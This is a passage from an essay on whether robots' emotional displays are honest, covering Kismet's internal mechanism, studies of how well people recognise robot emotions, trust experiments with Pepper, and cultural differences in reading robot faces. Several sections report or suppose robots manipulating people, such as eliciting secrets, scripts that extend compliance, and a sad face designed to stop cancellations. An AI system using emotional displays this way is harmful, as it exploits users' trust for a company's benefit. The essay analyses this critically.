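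People may value a chatbot's apology as an act without believing there is a feeling behind it. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between pairs of chatbot apologies. Participants generally preferred an apology that explained the error, but when the chatbot had given a woman gender-stereotyped career advice, they preferred one that acknowledged the harm. In about two thirds of their comments on whether chatbots are human-like, they stressed that chatbots lack qualities such as emotions or consciousness. These findings are consistent with that view, although the study did not ask whether participants found the apologies honest.

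Someone still has to be answerable for the apology. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Apology* that a valid admission of responsibility requires both having caused the harm and being accountable for it. A robot can cause a mistake, but the company that runs it is better placed to answer for one. The clerk's "I'm sorry" works partly because the shop can order more chocolate or give a refund. A robot could apologise on a company's behalf in the same way, provided the company then addresses the problem. Daily apologies for a fault that nobody intends to fix would be empty even if the robot had feelings.

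### Who gains from the convention

A display can suit the occasion and still serve the interests of someone other than the person it is aimed at. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script adapted to their cultural background. Another robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets". Exchanging secrets builds trust between people partly because both sides take a risk. The robot takes no risk, and the company that collects the answers may benefit a great deal from them.

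Suppose a companion robot looks sad when its owner says that she is cancelling her subscription. Sadness is a conventional response to a goodbye, so the display is appropriate in the ordinary sense. But if the company chose the sad face because it makes customers stay, the display is a sales technique that looks like an ordinary response. Danaher's argument allows for this objection. He insists on asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and he regards hidden state deception by a companion robot as a form of betrayal. Díaz and Blatter, who argue that an expression need not be genuine to give people a reason to respond, accept that an intention to manipulate can be a reason not to respond.

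Fischer agrees with the philosopher Andreas Matthias that, as a safeguard, a robot should always be able and willing to disclose what its emotional signals are when a user asks. In the subscription case, the owner would also need to know why the company chose the sad face, and she would have to think to ask before changing her mind.

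## The case that a display is honest when it reports a real machine state

If a robot's face droops because an internal variable has fallen, and the same variable makes the robot look for company, the droop carries true information about the robot, whether or not the robot feels anything. This suggests a position between Sparrow's and Fischer's. On this view, Sparrow is right that an honest display must reflect something inside the robot, but that something doesn't have to be a feeling. The view also implies, against Fischer, that a display can suit the occasion perfectly and still be false.

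The position depends on describing emotions by what they do. In an animal, fear responds to threats and gets the animal away from them. If a state in a robot does the same, it is a "functional" fear, whether or not the robot feels anything. The roboticist Arkin calls "emotions" a nebulous and relatively unscientific term, but argues that functional models of emotion are useful in working robots, from six-legged machines to humanoids.

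The best-documented early example is Kismet, the expressive head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the 1990s. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) puts the robot's "emotions" in quotation marks to show that she means an analogy with people and animals. She writes that an emotion in a living creature changes its body, behaviour, expression and subjective experience. For Kismet, she lists a triggering event, an appraisal of it, an expression and a tendency to act, but not subjective experience.

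### How Kismet's state became a face

Kismet had three drives: a social drive to be with people, a stimulation drive to play with toys and a fatigue drive to rest. The software tracked each as a number with an acceptable middle range. When nobody was around, the social drive drifted towards "under-stimulated". A person who came too close or moved too much pushed it towards "overwhelmed". Toys affected the stimulation drive similarly. The fatigue drive built up until Kismet went to sleep, which allowed all three drives to recover.

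The drives influenced a second set of numbers, which represented arousal, valence and stance (the inclination to approach or withdraw). Each ran from −1250 to 1250, and together they defined the robot's condition at any moment as a point in a three-dimensional space. A drive in its middle range raised valence. An under-stimulated drive lowered valence and arousal, a state Breazeal calls "bored" or, if it continued, "sorrow". An overwhelmed drive lowered valence but raised arousal, producing "distress".

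Events also moved the point, and their effect depended on what Kismet was doing. A toy moving at a moderate speed counted as desirable if Kismet was attending to its stimulation drive, but undesirable if Kismet was looking for people. A toy that came too close too fast counted as a threat, which Breazeal gave an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000.

At first the software simply averaged everything. A tired Kismet facing a threatening toy then came out slightly negative in valence and neutral in arousal, which was not enough to make it protect itself. Breazeal therefore gave each emotion a filter, so that fear, for example, drew only on contributions that fitted fear. The software then calculated how active each emotion was:

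A = E + B + P − d

Here E is the strength of the matching contributions, and B is a constant that makes the emotion easier to trigger. P is a bonus for an emotion that is already active, which stops the robot switching rapidly between emotions, and d is a decay that returns the emotion to its baseline within seconds. The system selected the most active emotion and sent its arousal, valence and stance to the face.

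The face was a blend of nine stored postures. Six marked the two ends of each scale, and the other three supplied the distinctive features of intense anger, fear and disgust. The arousal part of the blend was

α × (high-arousal posture) + (1 − α) × (low-arousal posture),

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose that α rises in a straight line with arousal and that the threatening toy is the only thing affecting Kismet. An arousal of 1200 gives α = (1200 + 1250) / 2500 = 0.98, so the robot shows almost the full high-arousal posture, with wide eyes and perked ears. By the same calculation, a valence of −1000 gives a weight of 0.1 to the contented posture and 0.9 to the unhappy one. Near the point for fear, a grimace largely replaces the ordinary stance postures. Breazeal had designed the postures beforehand, but the software worked out the blend during the interaction, so Kismet's expressions were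 generated in real time from predefined parts.

The winning emotion also changed what Kismet did. Fear activated a behaviour that closed its eyes and turned its head away. In an earlier version of the software, described in Breazeal and Scassellati's *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, sadness made it more likely to seek out people. In the later version, an emotion needed less activation to appear on the face than to trigger a behaviour, so a frightened expression came before an escape.

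### Fifty seconds with a toy

Breazeal and Scassellati plotted Kismet's drives, emotions and movements during a trial of about 50 seconds. At first Kismet looked sad and moved its eyes in search of a toy. After about 13 seconds a person presented one and Kismet began playing, which had satisfied its stimulation drive by about 20 seconds. The person kept moving the toy back and forth. At about 35 seconds the movement became too much, and Kismet looked displeased and then fearful as the drive entered its overwhelmed range. At 44 seconds it turned its head far enough to put the toy out of sight, and the drive began to recover.

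For several seconds before Kismet turned away, the person could have correctly learned from its face that the stimulation was above the robot's acceptable range, that more of it would make the robot withdraw, and that moving the toy more gently would probably help. Breazeal reports that people typically did back off when Kismet looked distressed. Time's *The Machine Nurturer* notes that Kismet also pulled away when people came too close for its cameras to see them well, so keeping a distance had a practical use too. But nothing in the software would have supported the conclusion that the toy was hurting Kismet.

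### Conditions for a truthful display

Kismet's fearful face was a truthful signal because it met three conditions:

- The internal state caused the display.
- The display varied with the state, growing stronger or weaker as the state did.
- The state had a role in the robot resembling the role of the emotion that the display suggested.

The MIT robot Cog shows that behaviour can appear to express a desire that did not cause it. In *Sociable Machines*, Breazeal (2000) recalls a day when Cog's arm was running a program that repeatedly reached and grasped, while a separate program turned its eyes and head towards anything that moved. The two programs did not communicate. When she wiggled an eraser on the table, Cog looked at it and seemed to be trying to pick it up. An onlooker would have thought Cog wanted the eraser, but the eraser had no influence on the arm.

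The storytelling robot's smile at the return of the lost dog is a less obvious failure. The software's place in the text causes the smile, which comes and goes as that place changes. But reaching a certain line does not make the robot more inclined to continue or to stay with the listener, as gladness might. At most, the smile accurately shows how far the story has got.

So the honesty of a display depends largely on how closely the machine state's role resembles that of the human emotion, which is a matter of degree. Kismet's anger resembled human anger fairly well. When the robot failed to reach a goal, its stance shifted slowly from withdrawal towards approach, and frustration turned into anger. Its sadness was less like the human kind. In another trial, Kismet looked sad when its caregiver moved out of view at about 28 seconds, and it searched for a face until the caregiver came back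 at about 42 seconds. That is a little like a baby missing a parent, but not much like grief, which is about a particular person and lasts much longer.

Even if one of a robot's expressions reports its internal state, others may not. According to MIT's project page, *Kismet, the robot*, the robot's face mirrored its "emotional" state but also served other communicative purposes. A viewer would have had to tell these uses apart to know which expressions reported a state.

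### Robots with something to lose

Kismet's states also differed from animal emotions because little depended on them. Breazeal designed the robot so that its "well-being" corresponded to conditions in which it could learn a lot from people. But Discover (1998) reported that Kismet wasn't really learning yet, and in 2003 Breazeal still listed learning from these exchanges as a next step. If nobody played with Kismet, its drives left their acceptable range and it looked sad, but the neglect didn't damage its machinery.

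In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots for which such states would matter more. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent's overriding goal should be to preserve itself, as living things do through homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body in a condition compatible with life. They would build such machines partly from soft materials, and they cite work on an electronic skin that detects and locates damage.

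Breazeal had already drawn on Damasio's hypothesis that the brain marks incoming information with its emotional significance when she attached arousal, valence and stance values to events. But she chose Kismet's values herself. A toy was bad for Kismet because she had entered −1000. If a robot had soft skin that could tear, and a tear could stop the robot working, the damage would be bad for its survival whatever number a designer entered. Suppose this robot winced when its skin tore, winced harder at a bigger tear, and then protected the damaged limb. Its wince would be a better report of something like pain than Kismet's grimace was of something like fear.

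Man and Damasio hope for more than this. "Today's robots lack feelings", they write in a passage quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), and they want machines with "equivalents to feeling". Their hope rests on Damasio's theory that the root of consciousness is a continuous representation of how close the organism's state is to the ideal, as Closer to Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness* explains. People who reject the theory have little reason to think that a self-preserving robot would feel anything. Self-regulation alone is not enough to persuade them. Man and Damasio's own example of an early self-stabilising machine is the homeostat, built by the cybernetician Ross Ashby, and hardly anyone would think it had feelings.

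If such a robot did feel, its displays could pass even Sparrow's test, and they could still be truthful in the functional sense if it didn't. Damasio distinguishes these bodily feelings from the feelings of emotions, so either way, a robot built on his principles might have something to report when it winced or looked exhausted, but not necessarily when it smiled at a picture or looked sorry about a late train.

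### Viewers see "sad", not a variable below its threshold

People who think unfelt displays are deceptive can accept everything about Kismet's mechanism and still object. Someone who sees the robot's head sink thinks that it is sad, not that its valence has dropped, and most people think of sadness as a feeling that hurts.

Breazeal describes a study in which five women, speaking five languages between them, praised, scolded, soothed and tried to get the attention of Kismet. The women read the robot's state well enough to steer it. One scolded it in a lower and lower voice until it frowned, then stopped. But several reported a strong emotional reaction when a scolding succeeded, and some turned to the experimenter looking anguished and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty". They may have thought they had hurt Kismet, but people can also feel guilty towards things they know to be unfeeling,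 as the AIBO owner did. The study shows that a display can inform people about a robot's behaviour and also provoke a response that the robot's state does not warrant.

*Encounters with Kismet and Cog* describes how Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues introduced sixty children to the two robots in 2001, when both had technical faults. When Kismet failed to respond, children suggested that it was shy, ill, asleep or speaking another language. Eight-year-old Jonathan decided that it had stopped talking to him because it liked his brothers better. Many children kept such explanations even after hearing that a part was broken. This is only indirect evidence about Kismet's emotional displays, because the children were mostly interpreting silence and babble. But it does suggest that a truthful display won't by itself stop people from believing more about a robot than the display reports.

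Kismet's designers did not want to keep those beliefs within such limits either. Breazeal and Scassellati write that a social robot must make people believe it has "beliefs, desires, and intentions". Breazeal thought it would help Kismet develop if people treated it as a fully responsive social creature before it was one, much as parents do with babies. Her papers put "emotions" in quotation marks, but people who met the robot could not see that qualification.

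A defender of the functional view could reply that the belief "it is sad" is partly true. It leads people to expect that Kismet will look for company and look happier when someone comes, and both expectations are correct. Only the belief that Kismet is suffering is false. This reply is fair, but it makes the display's honesty depend on which of these beliefs viewers form, and we can't find that out by examining Kismet's software.

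### People don't show everything they feel

Another objection comes from the view that emotional expression is a social act. People may hide their feelings out of kindness, as a nurse usually should when she feels disgust while dressing a wound, so it seems odd to demand that a robot's face always follow its internal state. A care robot that looked distressed whenever a person with dementia repeated a question would be a bad carer, even if it was reporting its state accurately.

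However, the conditions for a truthful display apply only to the displays a robot makes, so it does not have to show every state. When a tired Kismet faced a threatening toy, for example, it showed fear and not fatigue. The care robot could keep a neutral face without suggesting anything false.

The harder case is a robot that displays one state to hide another, as the nurse does if she smiles. Her smile seems acceptable because the patient doesn't need to know about her disgust. It would be much less acceptable if she were hiding a mistake with his medication. Similarly, a robot that lifts patients out of bed should not look calm when its grip is close to failing. Deciding which states a robot may hide requires a judgement about what people need to know, and the functional view does not provide one.

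It also needs a rule about which states designers may create. Breazeal intended Kismet's sorrowful face to attract people's attention, as a baby's crying does. Suppose a toy company copied the design but made the social drive fall twice as fast. The toy would look sad more often, and children would spend more time comforting it. Every display would be truthful, because the sadness would have a real cause and a real role in the toy's behaviour, but the company would have created the need in order to exploit it.

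## Whether people read predefined displays as intended

When Kismet grimaced because a toy was moving too fast, people usually backed off. If they had taken the grimace for delight, they might have moved the toy faster, and the grimace would have misinformed them even though it was a truthful report. Displays must also be readable under the other two views. A station robot fails to apologise for a late train if its regretful face looks like a smirk. In the broad sense of deception, a robot deceives people if they wrongly think it is angry with them, even if nobody designed it to look angry.

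Researchers look for such misreadings by measuring a display's recognition rate, the share of viewers who name the emotion the designer intended. A high rate doesn't show that viewers think the robot has that emotion. In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026) asked viewers which emotion the robot was trying to portray. People can answer that question about a cartoon character without thinking the character feels anything.

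### How the test affects the result

In *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction*, Fonseka, Bandara and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a forced-choice test, in which viewers pick one label from a list. The viewers saw still images of a silicone-skinned head displaying the six basic emotions and a neutral face, and 353 of their 420 answers (84%) were correct. Rogel and colleagues showed 100 people ten-second clips of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a moving head and antennae but no facial expressions. These viewers chose from a wheel of 20 emotions and were right 30.5% of the time.

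The second test was harder partly because guessing helps less with a longer list. Suppose that a share k of viewers recognise the display and the rest choose evenly among n labels. The recognition rate p is then

p = k + (1 − k)/n, so k = (p − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n).

Correcting for guessing lowers the receptionist's score from 84% to 81% with 7 labels, and Reachy Mini's from 30.5% to 27% with 20, so guessing explains very little of the gap. The robots differ greatly, but a long list also contains labels that are close in meaning. "Happiness" is the only clearly pleasant label among the seven, so a viewer who sees that the robot is pleased will probably choose it. The wheel offered joy, amusement, pleasure and love. When Reachy Mini showed sadness, 55% of viewers chose that exact label, but 98% chose some unpleasant, low-energy emotion.

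A short list can also make viewers seem to agree when they don't, because those who see no particular emotion still have to choose one. Both studies reduced this problem by recording answers that matched none of the emotions.

Researchers also choose between showing people still images and showing them video. A still usually shows an expression at its peak, but a working robot has to move into it from another expression. In *Emotive Response to a Hybrid-Face Robot and Translation to Consumer Social Robots*, a 2020 study of a robot face, showing the movement from a neutral expression made anger, fear, tiredness and disgust harder to recognise. The researchers suspected that the face moved at an unnatural speed. If so, tests with still images would have missed a fault that users would see.

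Researchers must also decide how much of the situation to reveal, because viewers with no context have less to go on than they would in life, while those with too much can work out the intended emotion without looking at the robot. In *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* (Fujii, Ishi and colleagues, 2025), more than 600 visitors to Expo 2025 in Japan described a situation to the android Nikola, which then made a facial expression to suit it. A visitor who has just described losing a pet already expects sadness, so their judgement shows more about whether the expression suits the situation than about whether people could recognise the emotion from the face alone.

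Designers often drop or improve their weakest displays before the main experiment. *EmoACT* tested 20 animations for the humanoid robot Pepper and kept only the two that viewers recognised best for each emotion. This is sensible design, but the surviving animations will get better results than a typical first attempt.

### Two decades of results

Stock-Homburg (2021), in *Survey of Emotions in Human–Robot Interactions*, reviewed research from 2000 to 2020, including 43 studies of how well people recognise robots' emotions. The average recognition rates, in per cent, were:

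| Emotion | Face | Body | Face and body | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 71 | 65 | 62 | 66 |
| Sadness | 68 | 73 | 56 | 66 |
| Surprise | 57 | 60 | 76 | 64 |
| Anger | 63 | 62 | 57 | 61 |
| Disgust | 54 | 31 | 66 | 50 |
| Fear | 39 | 57 | 36 | 44 |
| All six | 59 | 58 | 59 | 58 |

On average, people got about four in ten answers wrong. Fear was the hardest emotion to recognise, followed by disgust. Disgust seems easier to recognise from the face and fear from the body, but Stock-Homburg found no statistically significant difference between face and body for any emotion. People also did no better with a robot in the room than with images or video.

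These comparisons are rough because the studies used different robots, labels and procedures, mostly in laboratories and often with students. Finding no significant differences among such mixed results is weak evidence that the channels work equally well. The averages also obscure how much depends on the individual robot, since a badly designed frown on one machine lowers the average for anger.

Stock-Homburg notes that most average recognition rates are well above the 15% minimum recommended by early research, and proposes that future studies aim for at least 50%. Guessing among seven labels would produce about 15%. Even 50% is a low standard if the display is meant to inform people, because half of them could still misread it.

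### Fear and surprise

The best-known confusion is between fear and surprise, which both raise the brows and widen the eyes. With Fonseka and colleagues' receptionist, people recognized surprise most often (95%) and fear least often (70%). Seven of the 18 people who didn't recognize fear said it was surprise. In the *EmoACT* tests, viewers chose surprise more often than any other label for two of the animations meant to show fear. *Perception of Emotions in Human and Robot Faces* (2024) found the same confusion, and people in that study also often mistook disgust for anger.

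People misread human faces as well as robot ones. *Can a Humanoid Face be Expressive?* compared a robot with photographs of people, and 60% of answers to the photographs of frightened people were "surprise". Only 15 people took part, but the result suggests that designers who copy human expressions also copy their ambiguities. Gestures can be ambiguous too. *Human Perception of the Emotional Expressions of Humanoid Robot Body Movements* describes one movement that 64% of viewers read as happiness and 36% as surprise, and another that 65% read as anger and 32% as disgust.

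Fear is sometimes easier to read, however. In *Automated capture and transfer of human facial expressions to humanoid robots*, 40 people watched videos of a robot that simulates patients. They recognised fear, sadness and surprise particularly well, but joy and disgust less well. The robot moved and spoke, and its words probably helped people recognise the emotions.

The recognition rate for fear is the share of frightened faces that people call frightened. Someone facing a robot also needs to know how likely a face that looks frightened is to mean fear. Fonseka and colleagues' viewers answered "fear" 54 times, including 42 times for the frightened face and 10 for the sad one, so "fear" was right 78% of the time.

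That figure depends on viewers seeing each expression equally often. Suppose a robot shows 200 sad faces and 10 frightened ones, and people make mistakes at the same rates as before. They would see fear in about 33 of the sad faces and 7 of the frightened ones, so only about one in six of the faces they read as fear would be meant that way. A rare signal, such as a look of alarm when a care robot's grip is failing, therefore has to be very hard to confuse with common ones.

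### Complex emotions and gestures

Robots need to express more than six emotions in conversation. Sato, Namba and colleagues (2022), in *An Android for Emotional Interaction*, checked that the android Nikola could produce 17 of the movements in the Facial Action Coding System. Diel, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions*, then used published descriptions of human faces to program 22 more expressions, including awe, boredom, embarrassment and suspicion. They showed videos of the expressions, without context, to 120 people in Japan and 120 in Germany, who rated how well various emotion labels fitted each one.

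For 13 of the 22 expressions, people in both countries rated the intended label above the average of the other labels. This is an easy test because the average includes labels that plainly don't fit. Moral disgust passed in both countries, for example, although viewers thought hatred or scorn fitted the face better. Diel and colleagues recognised the problem and also checked which label viewers rated highest. This was the intended label in both countries for only three expressions (appal, sleepiness and suspicion), and in one country for another seven.

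Five expressions failed even the easy test in both countries: desire for food, embarrassment, flirtiness, scorn and shame. Nikola's lips may not pucker enough for flirting, and an embarrassed smile may look like an ordinary smile if viewers don't know what caused it. Shame did worst, with its label ranking 13th in Japan and 19th in Germany, where viewers mostly saw suspicion. A robot that displays shame after a mistake could therefore look suspicious of the person it let down.

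Diel and colleagues take some comfort from the many wrong answers that were at least close, such as amusement for relief. Rogel and colleagues similarly stress that people often understood the general character of Reachy Mini's displays. Across all ten displays, 66% of answers were correct about whether the emotion was pleasant, though guessing would get about half right. But people badly misread some displays. Everyone who chose a label for amusement picked a pleasant one, while 84% picked an unpleasant one for pleasure and 76% did so for love. Nobody recognised disgust.

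People can read a robot's gestures well when designers have refined them. Consoli, Mattutino and colleagues (2025), in *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots*, tested NAO, a small humanoid whose face cannot move. They had revised its gestures after feedback from users and gave each emotion an eye colour, partly borrowed from the film *Inside Out*, in which anger is red and sadness blue. Choosing from eleven emotions, students were right 87% of the time, older adults 72% and children 69%. Some viewers may have recognised the colour rather than the gesture.

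In the same study, NAO had two gestures for love, and older adults recognised one 90% of the time and the other 40%. Whether people recognise love from a robot therefore depends heavily on the design of the gesture. *Recognition of emotions and non-verbal communication characteristics in human-robot interactions*, a 2026 review by Őrsi, Korondi and colleagues, concludes that robots' gestures can be as easy to identify as people's, but only seven studies met its criteria. Consoli and colleagues describe a more mixed result from the robot Brian 2.0. Viewers recognised sadness better from the robot than from a human actor, but anger, fear and boredom better from the actor.

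### What a story adds

A situation can change what people see in a robot even when its behaviour stays the same. In *Ethical Considerations of (Contextually) Affective Robot Behaviour*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues first checked that people could distinguish three versions of Pepper's behaviour without help from the words. In short online videos, Pepper said "The country Brazil is named after a tree" in a happy, sad or unemotional manner, with different posture, head position, pitch and speed of speech for each. The 161 people who gave usable answers rated the three versions clearly differently on a five-point scale from sad to happy. However, they could not use this scale to report that the sad robot looked tired or afraid.

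In the second study, 48 students each heard Pepper tell a story about polar bear cubs. Half heard a cheerful version, told in either a happy or an unemotional manner, and half heard a sombre one, told in either a sad or an unemotional manner. This time the students could not distinguish the happy manner from the unemotional one, although they still rated the sad manner as less happy than either. They also rated Pepper as happier after the cheerful story (4.2) than after the sombre one (3.7), but it seemed slightly happy even when telling the sombre story.

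Van Maris and colleagues conclude that context leads people to project emotions onto a robot that isn't displaying them. That is plausible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of context. Half of the people who heard the sombre story also saw sad behaviour, which may have produced some or all of the difference. Comparing only the 24 people who saw unemotional behaviour would have separated the two causes, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

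If the conclusion is right, it complicates the charge of deception. Even if a company removed every smile from a storytelling robot, listeners might still think the robot was happy because the dog in the story came home. Some of the false belief would then come from the story and the listeners rather than the robot's face.

The study also found no effect of the robot's behaviour on the students' mood, their view of the robot or their willingness to accept it. Van Maris and colleagues take this to suggest that emotional deception may be a smaller concern than critics suppose. But the study had only 12 people in each condition and one short meeting, so it could easily have missed an effect. The same team's four-week study of older adults is a better test.

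### When expression raises liking or trust

People also judge the robot itself by its displays. In a study by Rogel and colleagues, viewers rated Reachy Mini's warmth on a seven-point scale at 5.20 when it showed amusement and 2.29 when it showed anger. They also tended to rate the robot as more trustworthy in clips that seemed more positive to them (a correlation of 0.31), although nothing in the ten-second clips showed whether it was reliable. If a designer can raise trust by making a robot look amused, a display that everyone reads correctly can still mislead people about how far to rely on the robot.

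Earlier work suggested that people might be more forgiving of a robot's mistakes if it was expressive. Robohub's *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a study suggesting that users would probably trust an expressive robot assistant more, even if it made mistakes, and that some might lie to it to spare its feelings. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) reports that people noticed a faulty robot's errors but liked it more than one that performed perfectly. Liking a faulty robot doesn't necessarily mean taking its advice, which a 2026 experiment measured directly.

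Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied trust in Pepper during face-to-face conversations. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening, and the rest met a motionless one. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

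Each man had three interactions with the robot, Pepper. They began with four minutes of small talk. He then chose an item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised his ranking, and he could change his mind. The robot made sense in the first two interactions, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and asked him to repeat himself.

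Pepper's errors caused most of the loss of trust, which fell sharply whether or not the robot was expressive. Its influence score, based on how often participants changed a decision to match its suggestion, also fell from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

It is less clear whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. Drexel's account instead says the groups differed in what followed, since declining trust predicted less willingness to take advice only in the expressive group.

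The brain and hormone measurements also differed between the groups. The researchers used a forehead sensor to track oxygen levels in the front of the brain and saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in a region that monitors broken expectations and in another that people use to infer what others intend. *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), an article by Ayaz, de Visser and other members of the research team, reports that closer coordination between these regions predicted higher oxytocin, which in turn predicted lower trust and less influence. They interpret the hormone as a sign of wariness, and they think that people treated the expressive robot's errors as social offences and the motionless robot's as malfunctions.

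This chain of predictions came from exploratory analyses, and with about 25 men in each group, a correlation can appear in one group and not the other by chance. The errors also came in the third interaction, when participants had already spent a long time with the robot. Topoglu and colleagues checked their results with a different order and better-spaced measurements, and found small effects in the same direction. All the participants were young men, and the sensor could not reach deeper parts of the brain. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore much stronger than the evidence about oxytocin.

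Pepper's nods and "uh-huhs" displayed attention more than emotion, but the experiment is still relevant to honesty because these signals suggest that the robot is following what someone says. But Pepper then interrupted and gave irrelevant replies. A participant who became wary had good reason to, because the nods were poor evidence of understanding. The motionless robot failed at the same tasks without first appearing to follow the conversation.

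## How culture and gender change what a display means

An average recognition rate can hide large differences between groups of viewers. Trovato (2014), in *Development of culturally-adaptive non-verbal communication capabilities for humanoid robots*, showed people photographs of KOBIAN-R, a humanoid robot with a movable face, and asked them to choose one of six labels for each expression. More than half of the viewers from Western countries and Asia recognised the face meant to show apprehension. Only 2 of 26 Egyptians did, fewer than the four or so expected from guessing. If the robot had made this face because its grip was slipping, the display would have been truthful for everyone, but it would have misinformed most of the Egyptians.

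### Why people can read the same face differently

One possible cause is that people from different cultures look at different parts of the face. Western emoticons mostly change the shape of the mouth, while Japanese ones mostly change the eyes. Some psychologists infer that Westerners judge emotion more from the mouth and East Asians more from the eyes, and studies of eye movements seemed to support them. If they are right, a robot that smiles only with its mouth will look happier to an American than to a Japanese viewer. But people also look at faces to judge gender, confidence and attractiveness, so where they look doesn't show which features they use to judge emotion. People from any culture may also need to see more than the eyes, since *Perception of Emotions in Human and Robot Faces* found that people recognised emotions less accurately, on both human and robot faces, when they could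 see only the eye region.

Societies also have different rules about which emotions to show and to whom, and these rules shape what viewers expect. A slight frown on a robot receptionist may look like serious anger to customers used to shop staff who rarely show irritation, but may go unnoticed by those used to staff who frown freely. Fischer and colleagues looked for such a difference between Danes and Germans in their chocolate survey, but did not clearly establish one.

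Some displays use symbols that viewers have to learn. In Japanese comics, crossed veins on the forehead mean anger, a drop of sweat means anxiety and a blue brow means fear. Readers of these comics understand the signs at once, but someone else might mistake a robot's blue forehead for a status light.

Viewers also have stereotypes about who feels what. If they expect women to be kind, they may hardly notice kindness from a robot with a woman's name but find it striking when the robot isn't kind.

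### The dispute over universal expressions

How much these influences matter depends partly on whether facial expressions of emotion are universal, which researchers have long disputed. From the 1960s, the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues argued that people everywhere share a small set of basic emotions and the facial expressions that go with them. They explained cultural differences mainly by local rules that lead people to hide or exaggerate a shared expression. From the 1980s, James Russell, David Matsumoto and others challenged the evidence for this view. Rachael Jack and her colleagues went further in 2012, concluding from experiments with computer-generated faces that expressions of emotion "are not culturally universal". In a more moderate later review, Chen and Jack (2017) concluded that people around the world read happiness, sadness and surprise in similar ways, but differ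 more over fear, disgust and anger.

Much of the recent evidence that emotional expressions are not universal comes from digital avatars. Some are so cartoon-like that their movements are hard to match to those of a human face. It is also unclear how far the results apply to physical robots.

Most expressive robot faces show Ekman's basic emotions, using movements from the Facial Action Coding System, which grew out of his research. A robot can copy those movements exactly, but researchers disagree about whether viewers in Cairo and Chicago will take them to mean the same thing.

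### KOBIAN-R's Western and Japanese faces

KOBIAN-R's head can make 24 independent movements. Trovato's software represents an emotion or attitude as six numbers, each on a scale from −99 to 99, and converts them into positions for the neck and the parts of the face. Fear is 66 on one scale, surprise is 66 on another, and setting both to 66 produces awe. The robot can therefore make expressions that nobody designed individually, but the conversion rules came from American and European research.

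The first survey used 12 of these expressions, including awe, remorse, disbelief and rebuke. The 25 Westerners chose the intended label 67% of the time and the 22 Asians 47%, a statistically significant difference. The 26 Egyptians, whom Trovato added later, chose it 44% of the time. The gaps varied widely by expression. All ten Italians recognised awe, but only 36% of the Asians did. The Egyptians recognised rebuke (85%) and remorse (73%) about as well as the other viewers did.

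These results suggest that a face based on Western research is easier for Westerners to read. They don't show that Egyptians or Asians are worse at reading faces in general, because the survey included no expressions based on Egyptian or Asian research. The groups were also small, and part of the gap may come from the labels, since words such as "awe" and "apprehension" are hard to translate exactly.

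To make a Japanese version of the face, Trovato asked a professional illustrator and three amateur cartoonists from Japan to draw the expressions. Some of the eyebrows they drew had shapes that no human face can make, so Trovato gave the robot an extra set of exaggerated eyebrow positions. In a second survey, people saw two versions of each of eight expressions and chose the more fitting one. They also compared faces with and without a comic symbol. The table gives the average percentage who preferred each option, and the rest had no preference.

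| Viewers | Western face | Japanese face | With symbol | Without symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 57 | 33 | 32 | 36 |
| Egypt | 56 | 31 | 49 | 31 |
| Asia outside Japan | 42 | 49 | 64 | 14 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 78 | 14 |

Westerners and Egyptians preferred the Western faces, but Japanese viewers were almost evenly divided overall. For incomprehension, 85% of the Japanese viewers chose the Japanese version, so they must on average have preferred the Western versions of the other seven expressions. Input from Japanese artists therefore helped a great deal with incomprehension but apparently not much with the rest.

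The symbols divided the groups more clearly. Most Japanese viewers liked all of them. Only red cheeks and tears appealed to at least half of the Westerners, while at least half of the Egyptians also liked the question mark. The robot could turn its brow blue but could not yet display the other symbols, so Trovato added them to the photographs.

The journal article on this work, *Cross-Cultural Perspectives on Emotion Expressive Humanoid Robotic Head* (2013), concludes that the results confirmed that customised expressions are effective. But the second survey measured which face people preferred, not whether they could tell what the new faces meant, so we can't tell whether customising the faces would lead fewer people to misread the robot.

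In 2014, Kishi, Trovato and colleagues tested recognition using a robot head that could display comic marks. On average, viewers recognised the six basic emotions more than 90% of the time. Germans recognised disgust and surprise significantly less often than Japanese viewers did. They did better on fear, although a Japanese code was supposed to make the emotions clear to Japanese viewers in particular.

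### When culture made little difference

Bennett and Šabanović (2015) found much smaller differences in *The effects of culture and context on perceptions of robotic facial expressions*. Their robot, MiRAE, has a simple face on which only the eyes, eyebrows and mouth move. They tested 93 students: Japanese people living in Japan, East Asians who had spent about ten months in the United States on average, and Americans. Students in both countries watched the same robot in person as it showed happiness, sadness, anger, fear and surprise. East Asians and Westerners did not differ significantly in how often they recognised these expressions, except for fear.

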